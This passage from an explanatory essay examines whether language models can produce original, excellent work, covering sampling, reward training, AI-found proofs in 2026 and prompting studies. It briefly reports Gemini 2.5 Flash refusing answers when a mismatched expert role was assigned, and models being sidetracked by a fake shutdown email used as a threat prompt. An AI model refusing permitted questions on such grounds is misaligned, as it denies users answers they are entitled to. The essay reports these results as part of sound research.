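Cropley's example concerns the next word, but readers judge whole works. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* explains that a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each computed from the words before it. If each of 100 words has a probability of 0.5, the text has a probability of about 8 in $10^{31}$. Almost certainly nobody has written that text before, even though each word was easy to guess.

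An improbable text can still express a stale idea, since there are countless ways to write that time is a river. More importantly, one unusual choice changes which later words are probable. Suppose a story opens with a bailiff who has come to repossess a church organ. Few writers would start there, but after that opening, "pipes" and "vicar" are likely words. The model could then take a probable word at every step and still write an unusual story.

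Making that first choice well may be harder for models that learn one word at a time. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a joke about what kind of shoes spies wear, with the answer "sneakers". The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it before choosing spies and shoes. The researchers built small artificial tasks with the same structure, in which a model had to name two linked items and then the item that connected them. They scored models by the share of outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from each other.

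Models trained to predict one token at a time scored lower and copied more from their training data than models trained to predict several tokens together. This is better evidence of a limit than Cropley's formula because it comes with a mechanism and a test. But Nagarajan and colleagues describe the problem as inefficient use of data, not as an impossibility. Training on one token at a time still produced some original answers, but fewer.

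Another of their results is direct evidence against a trade-off at every word. They put a random string in front of each training example, then gave the trained model new random strings and always took its most probable token. The model still produced valid, original answers, sometimes more of them than it did with a raised temperature. The tasks are far simpler than writing a story, but the result shows that originality doesn't require improbable words.

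### Is a probable text a good one?

Cropley's other premise is that probability measures effectiveness. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), 146 crowd workers rated 100 sentences to which a model had assigned different probabilities. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) reports that the best text has a level of surprise near the model's entropy, which is the average surprise of the text it produces when sampling freely. On this evidence, good writing contains a normal amount of surprise, and the most probable text contains too little.

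*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) seems to support Cropley, since every change to the sampling method that increased novelty also reduced quality. But its measure of quality was perplexity, so improbable text counted as poor by definition.

Padmakumar, Chen and Pan (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, avoided this by scoring quality separately. They measured originality as the share of short word sequences that didn't occur in the training data, and tested models on stories, poems and unusual uses of tools. For any one model, sampling tricks raised originality but lowered quality, as Cropley would expect. But larger models and post-trained ones achieved better combinations of the two. If a model went from 0.5 to 0.7 on both measures, for example, Cropley's product would rise from 0.25 to 0.49.

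Effective text can be improbable, as in Anna's tax advice. A routine letter about selling a home would rarely mention a deadline in August 2027, but mentioning it makes this letter better.

### Choosing among many attempts

Dolan notes that the argument assumes simple ways of picking words and leaves out prompting strategies and human editing. It also leaves out selection, which matters because unusual ideas are worse on average but not always. Suppose one unusual idea in 200 is excellent. A model that produces 1,000 unusual ideas has a 99% chance of producing at least one excellent one, and a reliable judge could then find it. It would be both novel and effective, although the average idea was neither useful nor memorable.

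Some of Cropley's critics made a similar point. Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* collected reactions, mostly from business people. One of them described creativity as generation plus selection for a purpose. Alesha Brown, who runs a publishing company, was more sympathetic to Cropley. She said no model risks its reputation or income for an idea, but she considered this an argument about agency and depth, not an "ironclad mathematical proof". Her point is about why people make art, so it doesn't settle whether readers could find a model's work excellent.

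Post-training raises another problem for the formula, because one minus the model's own probability stops measuring novelty once the model no longer simply imitates people. In the solution from the section on training, each answer's probability is proportional to its base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the base model gives a brilliant answer one time in a million, all the other answers earn equal rewards, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the brilliant answer's reward is higher by 1.5, the trained model gives it about three times as often as all the others combined, even though it is still just as rare in human writing.

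### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Even without rewards, a model can do better than the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show that lowering the temperature can be enough, because it has the effect of a vote among those people. The table shows a small example with three chess players who each make one blunder.

| Position | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Most common move |
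|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blunder | Best move | Best move | Best move |
| 2 | Best move | Blunder | Best move | Best move |
| 3 | Best move | Best move | Blunder | Best move |

Each player finds the best move in two positions out of three. A model that has learned the mixture of their moves also finds it 67% of the time at a temperature of 1. The rate rises to 80% at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

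The vote fails when the players share an error. If all three make the same blunder in position 3 and play the other two positions perfectly, each gets two out of three, and so does the model at any temperature. Similarly, if most letters about home sales leave out the moving five-year window, a model that follows the majority will leave it out too.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on games from the chess site Lichess. The models saw only the moves and results, never the rules or a board, and received no reward for winning. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, and another from players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both played at around 1500. For the first model, the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, probably those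 where many players blunder in different ways.

A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The stronger group's games were less varied, which fits this explanation, but three groups of players are too few to confirm it. The researchers also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts. The method suits chess better than fiction, because the most common way to open a story is often the dullest.

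*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two further ways a model can surpass its sources, and credits Tom Cunningham with a similar argument from 2023. The experiments used facts about fictional people and places, so the models couldn't already know the answers. With 100 simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a model learned to answer more than 80% of the questions correctly. About 20 experts agreed on each right answer, while the others' mistakes were scattered over many wrong ones.

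When many people make the same error, a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Specialists in property tax probably write more about the five-year window than others do, so their knowledge may outweigh a common misconception. In Abreu and colleagues' tests, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough such specialists, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

A model can also combine facts known to different experts. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born. No expert in the data could answer questions of this kind, such as where the book's author was born. A model answered them correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple statistical guess. Writing out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%. The facts came in sentences made from templates, so the experiment shows that a model can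 combine facts this way, but not how often this happens in real writing.

### Rewards for correct results

A model trained on checkable results doesn't need an example to imitate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward comes from an automatic check, such as verifying a proof or running code, instead of from people's preferences. An argument no one has published that passes the check earns the same reward as one from a textbook.

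In a common version of this training, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt $i$ gets credit according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

The reward $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one attempt in eight is correct, its credit is about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4, so training strongly reinforces the rare success. But if all eight fail, every credit is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problems that most exceed its ability.

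This could mean that rewards only make a model more reliable at what it can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for that view. Like Li and colleagues, they found that such training makes a model more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt but less likely to solve it over many. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems from another set, they found at least one valid solution to 24 of them.

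Cai and colleagues got a different result with a three-round method. In each round, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, gave it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then trained it with rewards. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained models solved on average 9.8 percentage points more problems than their base versions, while ordinary reward training lowered the figure by 0.5 points. A teacher model supplied the worked solutions, so some of the new ability came from outside the trained model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that ordinary reward training can make a model lose solutions its base version could reach, and that this loss must be prevented before anyone can judge whether a method adds new ones.

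Saying that a solution was "already in" the base model is also a weak claim. Suppose a proof needs three separate insights, and the base model has a 1% chance of each. It can produce every step, but it would find the whole proof only about once in a million attempts, which for practical purposes puts the proof out of reach. If practice on easier problems raises each chance to 50%, the model would find the proof once in eight attempts.

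### What models proved in 2026

The experiments on reward training used small models, and by late 2026 much stronger systems had solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for years. One was a conjecture that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 about polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. They proposed that if the values vary enough, changing some single bit must have a sizeable effect, however many bits there are. It follows that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

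PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model found a proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Four researchers at Stanford, who had proved a special case in August, read the full proof and wrote that it extends several earlier lines of work and that "everything is brought together in a rather magical way".

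The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is correct, and nobody had found one before, so it is hard to call it amateur work. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that some specialists and graduate students had built whole research programmes around the problem. He thinks people would very likely have solved it given some more years. The proof is therefore evidence of professional ability or better, but not of ideas that people could never have had.

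A result about matrix multiplication bears more directly on typical answers. Multiplying two large $n$-by-$n$ grids of numbers takes roughly $n^\omega$ steps, and mathematicians had been trying to find the exact value of $\omega$ since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that some colleagues were extremely confident it was 2. In November, OpenAI's AI proved that it is 9/4. A system that could only repeat the prevailing opinion would have answered 2.

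These results refute the claim that there is a ceiling on what systems built around language models can achieve, at least in mathematics. They don't show how much training, long search and the checker each contributed. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much PSI's research system added beyond the model itself. Someone could therefore defend a narrower version of Cropley's claim, about a base model that answers once with no search or feedback, though few people now use language models that way.

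### Essays, advice and fiction

No program can check whether an essay is insightful, so success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to essays. The nearest substitutes are ratings from people and AI judges, but both favor polished writing, which can skew both training and a search through many drafts. In the same month as the proof about matrix multiplication, every model in Hong's test at Epoch AI still fell short.

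Even in mathematics, a proof checker tests only part of what people value in a proof. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Lean can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, but it can't check whether a person could learn anything from reading them. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which may take years.

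Advice is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than fiction. A program could test a tax letter's dates against the five-year rule for every possible sale date, and training on that test would reward a model for mentioning August 2027. That training would not reward a warning that nobody had thought to include in the test, and the test would not show whether Anna would understand the letter. The ceiling for fiction probably depends more on whose judgment developers use in training and selection than on the model writing one word at a time.

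### Finding where a limit lies

If a system never produces excellent work, the cause may be its architecture, training, prompt or method for choosing among its answers. An evaluator can look for the cause by changing one of these at a time.

| Possible source | What to change | Sign that this was the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Have experts read the rejected answers | Some of them are excellent |
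| Prompt | Give the same model better context or instructions | Excellent answers begin to appear |
| Training | Retrain the same network on better examples or rewards | It produces excellent work under the old prompt |
| Architecture | Train a different kind of network on the same data | It succeeds where every version of the old one failed |

Architecture is the hardest cause to establish, because a failure after retraining may only mean that the new training was also poor. Several apparent limits of architecture have turned out to have other causes. Nagarajan and colleagues raised an existing model's originality with multi-token training, without changing its architecture. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on an author's books was enough to win over the expert readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study.

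The same reasoning applies to Anna's case, in which Opus always caught the deadline and Astra never did. Both are language models, so whatever held Astra back can't be a limit that all language models share. The cause may have been its training, or Astra may only have needed to be asked what would happen if the sale were delayed.

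## What prompting changes and what it leaves alone

A model may be able to state the tax rule behind Anna's deadline and still leave it out because nobody asked about delays. Elicitation means using prompts, examples, background material and tools to get the best work a model can do. Without elicitation, a poor answer is weak evidence of what the model can do.

Changing the prompt changes the probability of every possible answer. The table lists five kinds of prompt change and the expected effect of each.

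| What the prompt adds | Average quality | Spread of quality | Best answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts or requirements | Rises | Narrows, because the model guesses less | Rise if no attempt could have guessed them |
| Examples of good work | Rises if the model picks up what makes them good | Narrows towards the examples | May rise to the examples' level |
| A role, or a call for excellent work | Changes little | Hard to predict | Change little, except perhaps in style |
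| A request for several candidates | May fall slightly | May widen | Rise if some candidates are better and someone can pick them out |
| Checking and revision | Rises | Narrows as the worst faults disappear | Change little unless revision also improves sound answers |

### Facts and requirements the model lacks

Suppose a client wants a two-page summary but the request doesn't mention length. A model that guesses the length correctly writes an answer worth 80 on average, and one that guesses wrongly writes an answer worth 50. If $q$ is the chance of a right guess, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the two averages, stating the length changes the results by

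$$\text{gain in mean} = (1-q)(m_1-m_0) \qquad \text{variance removed} = q(1-q)(m_1-m_0)^2$$

With $q$ at 40%, the average rises from 62 to 80, but the best answers hardly change because four in ten attempts already had the right length. The model could not guess the date Anna moved out of her condo, however. For a fact like that, $q$ is zero, and supplying it can improve even the best answer.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested this directly in GDPval by shortening the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The short prompts left out details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts graded GPT-5's work on them as worse, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context. The desktop agent in the section on repeated runs had the same difficulty with vague requests.

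Even a formatting instruction can affect a model's score. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Scores fell when they removed the line specifying how to state the answer.

Adding general advice to a prompt helps less reliably than adding a requirement it was missing. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested several prompts on two small models, with 30 cases for each kind of task. The tasks included extracting data in JSON, a strict machine-readable format, and answering questions from supplied documents with citations. The table shows how many cases passed every check.

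| Task and model | Basic prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction, Llama 3 | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Data extraction, Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Cited answers, Llama 3 | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Cited answers, Qwen 2.5 | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Exact instructions, Llama 3 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Exact instructions, Qwen 2.5 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The same generic rules raised Qwen's score on extraction from 4 to 22 and lowered its score on cited answers from 26 to 9. Chance is unlikely to explain either change. Llama's rise from 19 to 22 could easily be chance. Commey also tried guidance that told the models to keep to each task's own rules, but both still did worse on cited answers than with the basic prompt.

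Much of the huge gain in the extraction results reflects cleaner formatting rather than greater ability. With the basic prompt, the models often put formatting marks or explanations around the data, and any output with extra text failed the check. The check for cited answers was also crude, because it looked only for citation markers and expected words. Commey ran each case once, wrote both the prompts and the tests, and generated some of the cases from templates. The study is good evidence that a sensible-looking prompt can do harm, but the size of the effect may be very different in larger models.

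### Examples of the standard wanted

Examples can convey a standard that is hard to describe. If a prompt contains two tax letters that each include a deadline warning, the model is more likely to include one in a third letter. It may also copy the letters' length and layout but miss what made the advice good, and its answers may all end up resembling the examples.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writing contest gives some idea of how much examples can help with difficult work. Including sample passages in the prompt wasn't enough to win over the expert readers, but fine-tuning GPT-4o on the authors' books was. The same network could therefore learn to do more than it did with the samples alone. The contest can't show how much the samples helped, because the models never competed without them.

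### Roles, threats and rewards

Telling an assistant that it is an expert may add little, because post-training already pushes it towards the answers people prefer. The instruction makes more sense for a base model, which should continue a physicist's answer differently from a child's because, on the web, the physicist's is more likely to be right.

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving six models an expert role made their answers more accurate in *Playing Pretend*, part of the Wharton School's Prompting Science series. They asked each question 25 times under each of twelve prompts, using all of GPQA Diamond and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from the MMLU-Pro test. No expert role reliably improved accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even when the expertise matched the subject.

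On MMLU-Pro, expert roles didn't significantly improve accuracy for five of the six models. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained 8.9 percentage points from the role of an engineering expert. Roles with little knowledge, such as a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese, often lowered accuracy. When its expert role didn't match the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

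The baseline in these tests already included the instruction "You are a very intelligent assistant", so the results show what a role adds to that sentence. Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn’t Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people assumed roles would help a lot when language models first came out, but that "it matters less today".

Threats and rewards did no better in an earlier report in the series, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025). Tips of up to a trillion dollars and threats such as kicking a puppy had no meaningful effect overall on the five models tested. One story about a mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on engineering questions by almost 10 points, but it didn't help the other models in the same way. A fake email about shutting the model down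 lowered some scores because Gemini models discussed the email instead of answering the question.

Wording can still matter a great deal on a single question. When Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, changing "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" raised or lowered accuracy on some questions by up to 60 percentage points, though the effects cancelled out over the whole set. They asked each question 100 times, so a 60-point difference is more than eight times its standard error and very unlikely to be chance.

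The study of threats and tips also found changes of up to 36 points on single questions, but it used only 25 attempts per question. With that few attempts, if a model is right about half the time, the standard error of a difference is 14 points, so a few swings of 36 points would turn up by chance among hundreds of questions. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt, so a user couldn't use even the real differences.

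These tests used multiple-choice questions, so they measured only whether answers were correct. They are good evidence that roles and bribes don't supply missing knowledge, but a request for an "excellent" memo might still produce a more thorough one. Basil and colleagues accept that roles may affect tone and approach. The models tested are also old now.

### When step-by-step instructions raise the average but not reliability

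Telling a model to "think step by step" works differently from giving it a role, because the model writes out intermediate results and can use them in its answer. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared this instruction with one to answer directly, again using GPQA Diamond and 25 attempts per question. Among models without built-in reasoning, average accuracy rose by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

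But the share of questions a model answered correctly on all 25 attempts rose for only one of these models. It fell by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, probably because longer reasoning sometimes led to mistakes on questions the model would otherwise have got right.

Suppose a model that answers directly is always right on 40% of questions and right 10% of the time on the rest, for an average accuracy of 46%. With step-by-step reasoning, it is right 97% of the time on the first group and 40% of the time on the second, which raises the average to 63%. But the chance of 25 correct answers in a row on a question in the first group falls to $0.97^{25}$, or 47%, so the share of all questions it gets right all 25 times falls from 40% to 19%.

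The instruction was little help to models trained to reason before answering. Accuracy rose by about 3% for o3-mini and o4-mini and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while answers took 20% to 80% longer. Most leading models now reason by default, so users probably have little to gain from adding the instruction.

### Asking for several candidates at once

According to the typicality theory, post-training sharpens a model's answers towards the most ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the theory, designed a prompting method called verbalized sampling to get around this without retraining:

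1. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke.
2. The model writes all five in a single answer, with a number beside each.
3. A program separates the jokes from the numbers. It can keep all five or draw one at random, using the numbers as weights.
4. The program repeats the request until it has enough. Six requests give 30 jokes.

A user can also get less typical candidates by asking only for those with a probability below, say, 0.1. The model writes these probabilities as text, and they may not match the ones the network computes for its words.

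The argument for the method starts from a model so collapsed that it gives only one answer to any prompt. Asked for a joke, it always tells the same one. Asked for a list, it always writes the same list, but a program can draw different jokes from it. If the list contains answers $y_1$ to $y_k$ with stated probabilities $p_1$ to $p_k$, the chance of drawing a particular answer $y$ is

$$P(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

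where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$ is 1 if item $i$ is that answer and 0 otherwise. A plain list has no weights, so every item is equally likely. With weights that match the base model's probabilities, the draws would have the base model's full variety. This holds exactly only if the list includes every possible answer, which is feasible for US states but not for jokes.

Zhang and colleagues tested prompts for naming US states and compared the answers with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. GPT-4.1 matched those frequencies most closely when it stated probabilities, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for a plain list and 0.54 when it named one state at a time. Zhang and colleagues call this a toy task, but the result suggests that a model's stated probabilities can contain real information.

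The creative writing results are averages over nine or more models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Variety in the table is one minus the average cosine similarity between answers, as a percentage. Quality is a score out of 100 from an AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
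| Variety of stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Variety of jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Quality of poems | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Quality of stories | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Quality of jokes | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. Asking for a plain list produced 59% to 89% of that gain, so most of the benefit came from asking for several answers together.

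*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers. It covered 92.8% of the valid ones with a plain request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. Asking for probabilities helped a small Llama model slightly.

### More variety without better answers

Zhang and colleagues also report that verbalized sampling raised human ratings of diversity by 25.7%. The raters judged how different two texts were, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). They weren't asked which text was best, so the increase doesn't show that quality improved. The 25.7% figure appears to come from poems by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average rating rose from 1.90 to 2.39. Average ratings also rose for stories by DeepSeek-R1, from 2.74 to 3.06, and for jokes by Qwen3-235B,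 from 1.83 to 3.01.

Verbalized sampling also recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in a test on Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies from several stages of training. The base model scored 22.5 for diversity. After training on preference data, the model scored 5.3 with ordinary prompts and about 15 with verbalized sampling. This is strong evidence that post-training hadn't erased the diversity in that model, but the scores don't measure quality.

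The average quality scores stayed flat or fell slightly. The flat result for poems depends on one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the judge. Its score rose the most, from 60.6 to 69.7, while the other eight models lost about 2 points on average. Two variants of the method, one that adds reasoning first and one spread over several turns, did better on poems but not on stories or jokes.

The best answers can improve without a higher average if quality becomes more variable. Verbalized sampling made the poems differ more from each other, but apparently not in quality. Averaged over the nine models, the spread of the judge's scores for poems was 8.4 points with both ordinary prompts and verbalized sampling. This figure is only a rough guide because it seems to combine differences between tasks with differences between attempts at the same task, and a judge that uses a narrow range of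 scores could miss an outstanding poem.

Asking for more candidates in one request, up to 20, increased variety further but generally lowered quality. Researchers pursue variety anyway because, as *PRISM* (2026) explains, rare but stronger answers are harder to find when repeated samples follow the same path. To see whether a prompt helps find such answers, an evaluator would have experts compare the best of, say, 30 answers under each prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that most evaluations measure either diversity or quality, but not both.

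Variety is useful when the user needs a set of answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics problems and trained a small Qwen model on them. The model's average score on three mathematics tests was 40.7% before this training. It fell to 34.5% after training on problems written one at a time, but rose to 42.1% with problems from the plain list and to 45.5% with problems from verbalized sampling.

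### Checking and revision

GPT-5's work on GDPval often had obvious formatting faults, so Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a long prompt that made the model check its work before submitting it. The model had to turn each page or slide into an image, look for text cut off or hard to read, compare the work with the instructions, and repeat these checks after fixing anything.

GPT-5 inspected its work this way in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. Serious formatting errors still affected 64% of its PowerPoint files, down from 86%.

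The agent's win rate against professionals rose by five percentage points. By the earlier estimate of time savings, this saves an expert about 20 minutes per task. But besides the prompt change, the agent could now download material from the web, and a GPT-5 judge chose the best of four attempts. The result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

A check of this kind mainly improves the worst outputs. It helps with faults a model can detect on inspection, such as a chart that runs off the page. If the model hasn't learned that the five-year window moves with the sale date, a general instruction to check the advice may only lead it to approve advice that omits this.

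### Two essays on Argentine labour history

In *A small experiment in academic writing* (2026), Lucas Poy, who knows the history of Argentine labour well, compared two AI essays on how historians have written about it. The first came from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the cheapest models available. The model produced the essay within two seconds from a one-sentence prompt for 1,500 words of academic prose on the period before 1930.

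Poy found no glaring errors but called the essay imprecise and very superficial. It contained no references and named only one historian, E. P. Thompson. It described the field as "fiercely contested" without setting out a single controversy. Poy thought most of its sentences would still work if someone replaced the Argentine names with Chilean or Italian ones.

For the second essay, Poy used Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model search for and save files. He told it to work in stages, base the essay on sources and avoid filler. After about 12 minutes it had collected 22 PDFs and made a table linking each claim to a passage with page numbers. It also listed works it couldn't get. Poy supplied six or seven of them, and the model finished the essay after about 12 more minutes of work.

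The comparison illustrates how much effort can go into one request, but it can't isolate the prompt's effect, because the model, tools, sources and time also changed. Separating the model's effect from that of the process would take two more essays.

| Model | One-sentence prompt | Staged work with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | Poy's first essay | Missing |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Missing | Poy's second essay |

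Suppose historians scored the first essay at 40 and the second at 80. If Opus scored 75 with the one-sentence prompt and Flash-Lite scored 45 with the full process, the model would account for most of the difference. If those two scores were reversed, most of the difference would come from the process. One essay for each combination of model and process would still be too few, since another run might score differently. The first essay also lacks references partly because the one-sentence prompt didn't include a request for them.

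### Telling a limit of the prompt from a limit of the model

An evaluator who suspects that a prompt is limiting the quality of a model's answers can improve the prompt and keep the model fixed. Experts then score the old and new answers without knowing which is which. Both prompts must get the same number of attempts, because the best of four answers will usually beat a single one even if the new prompt adds nothing.

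If better elicitation raises the quality of a system's best answers, the old prompt was what limited them. For system A, whose ceiling is around 70, some answers would now have to reach 80 or 90. A higher average wouldn't be enough to show this, because the average would also rise if the checks removed A's worst answers and its best stayed at 70.

If varied and serious effort doesn't raise the upper end of output quality, the evidence suggests that the model is the limit. A serious attempt would supply the relevant documents, show examples of excellent work, ask for different approaches and allow time for checking, rather than reword the same request twenty times. It would also use the model's highest reasoning setting, since more reasoning effort improved the results of both o3 and GPT-5 on GDPval.

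Failure still doesn't prove a limit. If a fraction $s$ of reasonable prompts would unlock excellent work, the chance that $m$ independently written prompts all miss it is

$$(1-s)^m$$

If $s$ is 5%, there is a 36% chance that twenty prompts would all fail, and it would take 59 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. Prompts written by one person are less informative than these figures suggest, because that person may overlook the same thing every time.

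A prompt can also raise quality by containing the expertise the evaluator wants to test. Suppose a second prompt about Anna's sale tells Astra that the five-year window moves with the sale date, so she must sell by the end of August 2027. An answer that repeats the deadline shows only that Astra can use a hint. Asking Astra to check how its advice would change if the sale were delayed is a much better test, because Anna could ask that without knowing any tax law. If Astra then finds the deadline, it missed it the first time because of the original prompt.

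Unlike expertise, facts about the client have to come from the client. Anna would have to tell a human adviser the date she moved out, and withholding it from the model would test only how well it guesses.

### How tuning on the test tasks inflates results

People usually find a good prompt by trying several and keeping the one with the highest score. If they report that score, part of it is luck. Suppose a model succeeds on a fraction $p$ of attempts under any of $m$ equally good prompts. On a test with $n$ equally hard tasks, the winning prompt's score will exceed the true success rate by about

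$$e_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $e_m$ is the expected highest of $m$ draws from a bell curve, as in the best-of-n formula. The table assumes a true success rate of 50%.

| Number of tasks | Best of 10 prompts | Best of 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 points too high | 23 points too high |
| 200 | 5 points too high | 9 points too high |
| 1,000 | 2 points too high | 4 points too high |

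The inflation is smaller if the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, since luck then affects fewer results. It is larger if people choose a different prompt for each task. In the Wharton tests, someone who picked the polite or the commanding version of each question after seeing the results could make GPT-4o look much more accurate, but most of that gain would disappear on a new set of questions.

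A prompt can also fit the test for reasons other than luck. The GDPval prompt told GPT-5 to leave out links to its files, which the viewing interface didn't support, and to avoid a special hyphen that displayed badly on some computers. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the prompt as general and not fitted to any one question, which seems fair, since most of its checks would help with any document. But they apparently wrote it after seeing GPT-5's failures on the same set of tasks, so testing it on new tasks would give a better estimate of its benefit than the five-point gain.

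The remedy is to divide the tasks before writing any prompts. With 200 tasks, an evaluator could use 100 to develop and choose a prompt, then run the chosen prompt once on the other 100 and report only that result. Related tasks should stay in the same half, or the first half may give hints about the test tasks. An evaluator comparing two systems should put the same effort into tuning each, or the better-tuned one may seem to be the better model.

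## One evaluation worked through from design to verdict

Suppose a government department is considering an AI assistant for its policy briefings, the two-page notes that ministers read before making a decision. Staff who have tried the assistant agree that its briefings read well, but they can't tell whether the work is consistently good or consistently average. The department, the assistant and all the results are fictional, but the formulas are standard and the published studies are real.

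PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025) describes a UK trial that compared an evidence review by people with one produced with AI help. Officials judged the human first draft stronger, and it took 18.25 hours to revise, compared with 27.5 for the AI-assisted draft. The trial compared only one pair of reports, so it can't show whether the result would be the same on another subject.

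### Tasks, prompts and human briefings

The department writes 40 tasks, each on a different policy question and with room for excellent work. One asks whether to extend a pilot scheme that gives apprentices free bus travel. According to the attached evaluation, the pilot paid for itself, but a footnote in a separate budget paper mentions that a grant covering a third of the cost ends next year. A competent briefing summarises the evaluation correctly, while an excellent one also finds the footnote and explains how it changes the decision.

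Forty separate questions are much more informative than ten questions with four variants each. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a small model's score on 100 mathematics problems depended on which problems were drawn. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

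The assistant attempts every task ten times under each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt is the one-sentence request that staff use now.
- The detailed prompt adds the minister's decision, the format and two examples of good briefings.
- The tuned prompt is a version of the detailed one that staff have improved on 20 other tasks.

Keeping those 20 tasks separate matters. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of public AI evaluation bodies, describes tuning on the reported tasks as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using 70% to 80% of tasks for tuning as a starting point, but says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more than the percentage. The department uses only a third for tuning because it needs as many tasks as possible for the final test.

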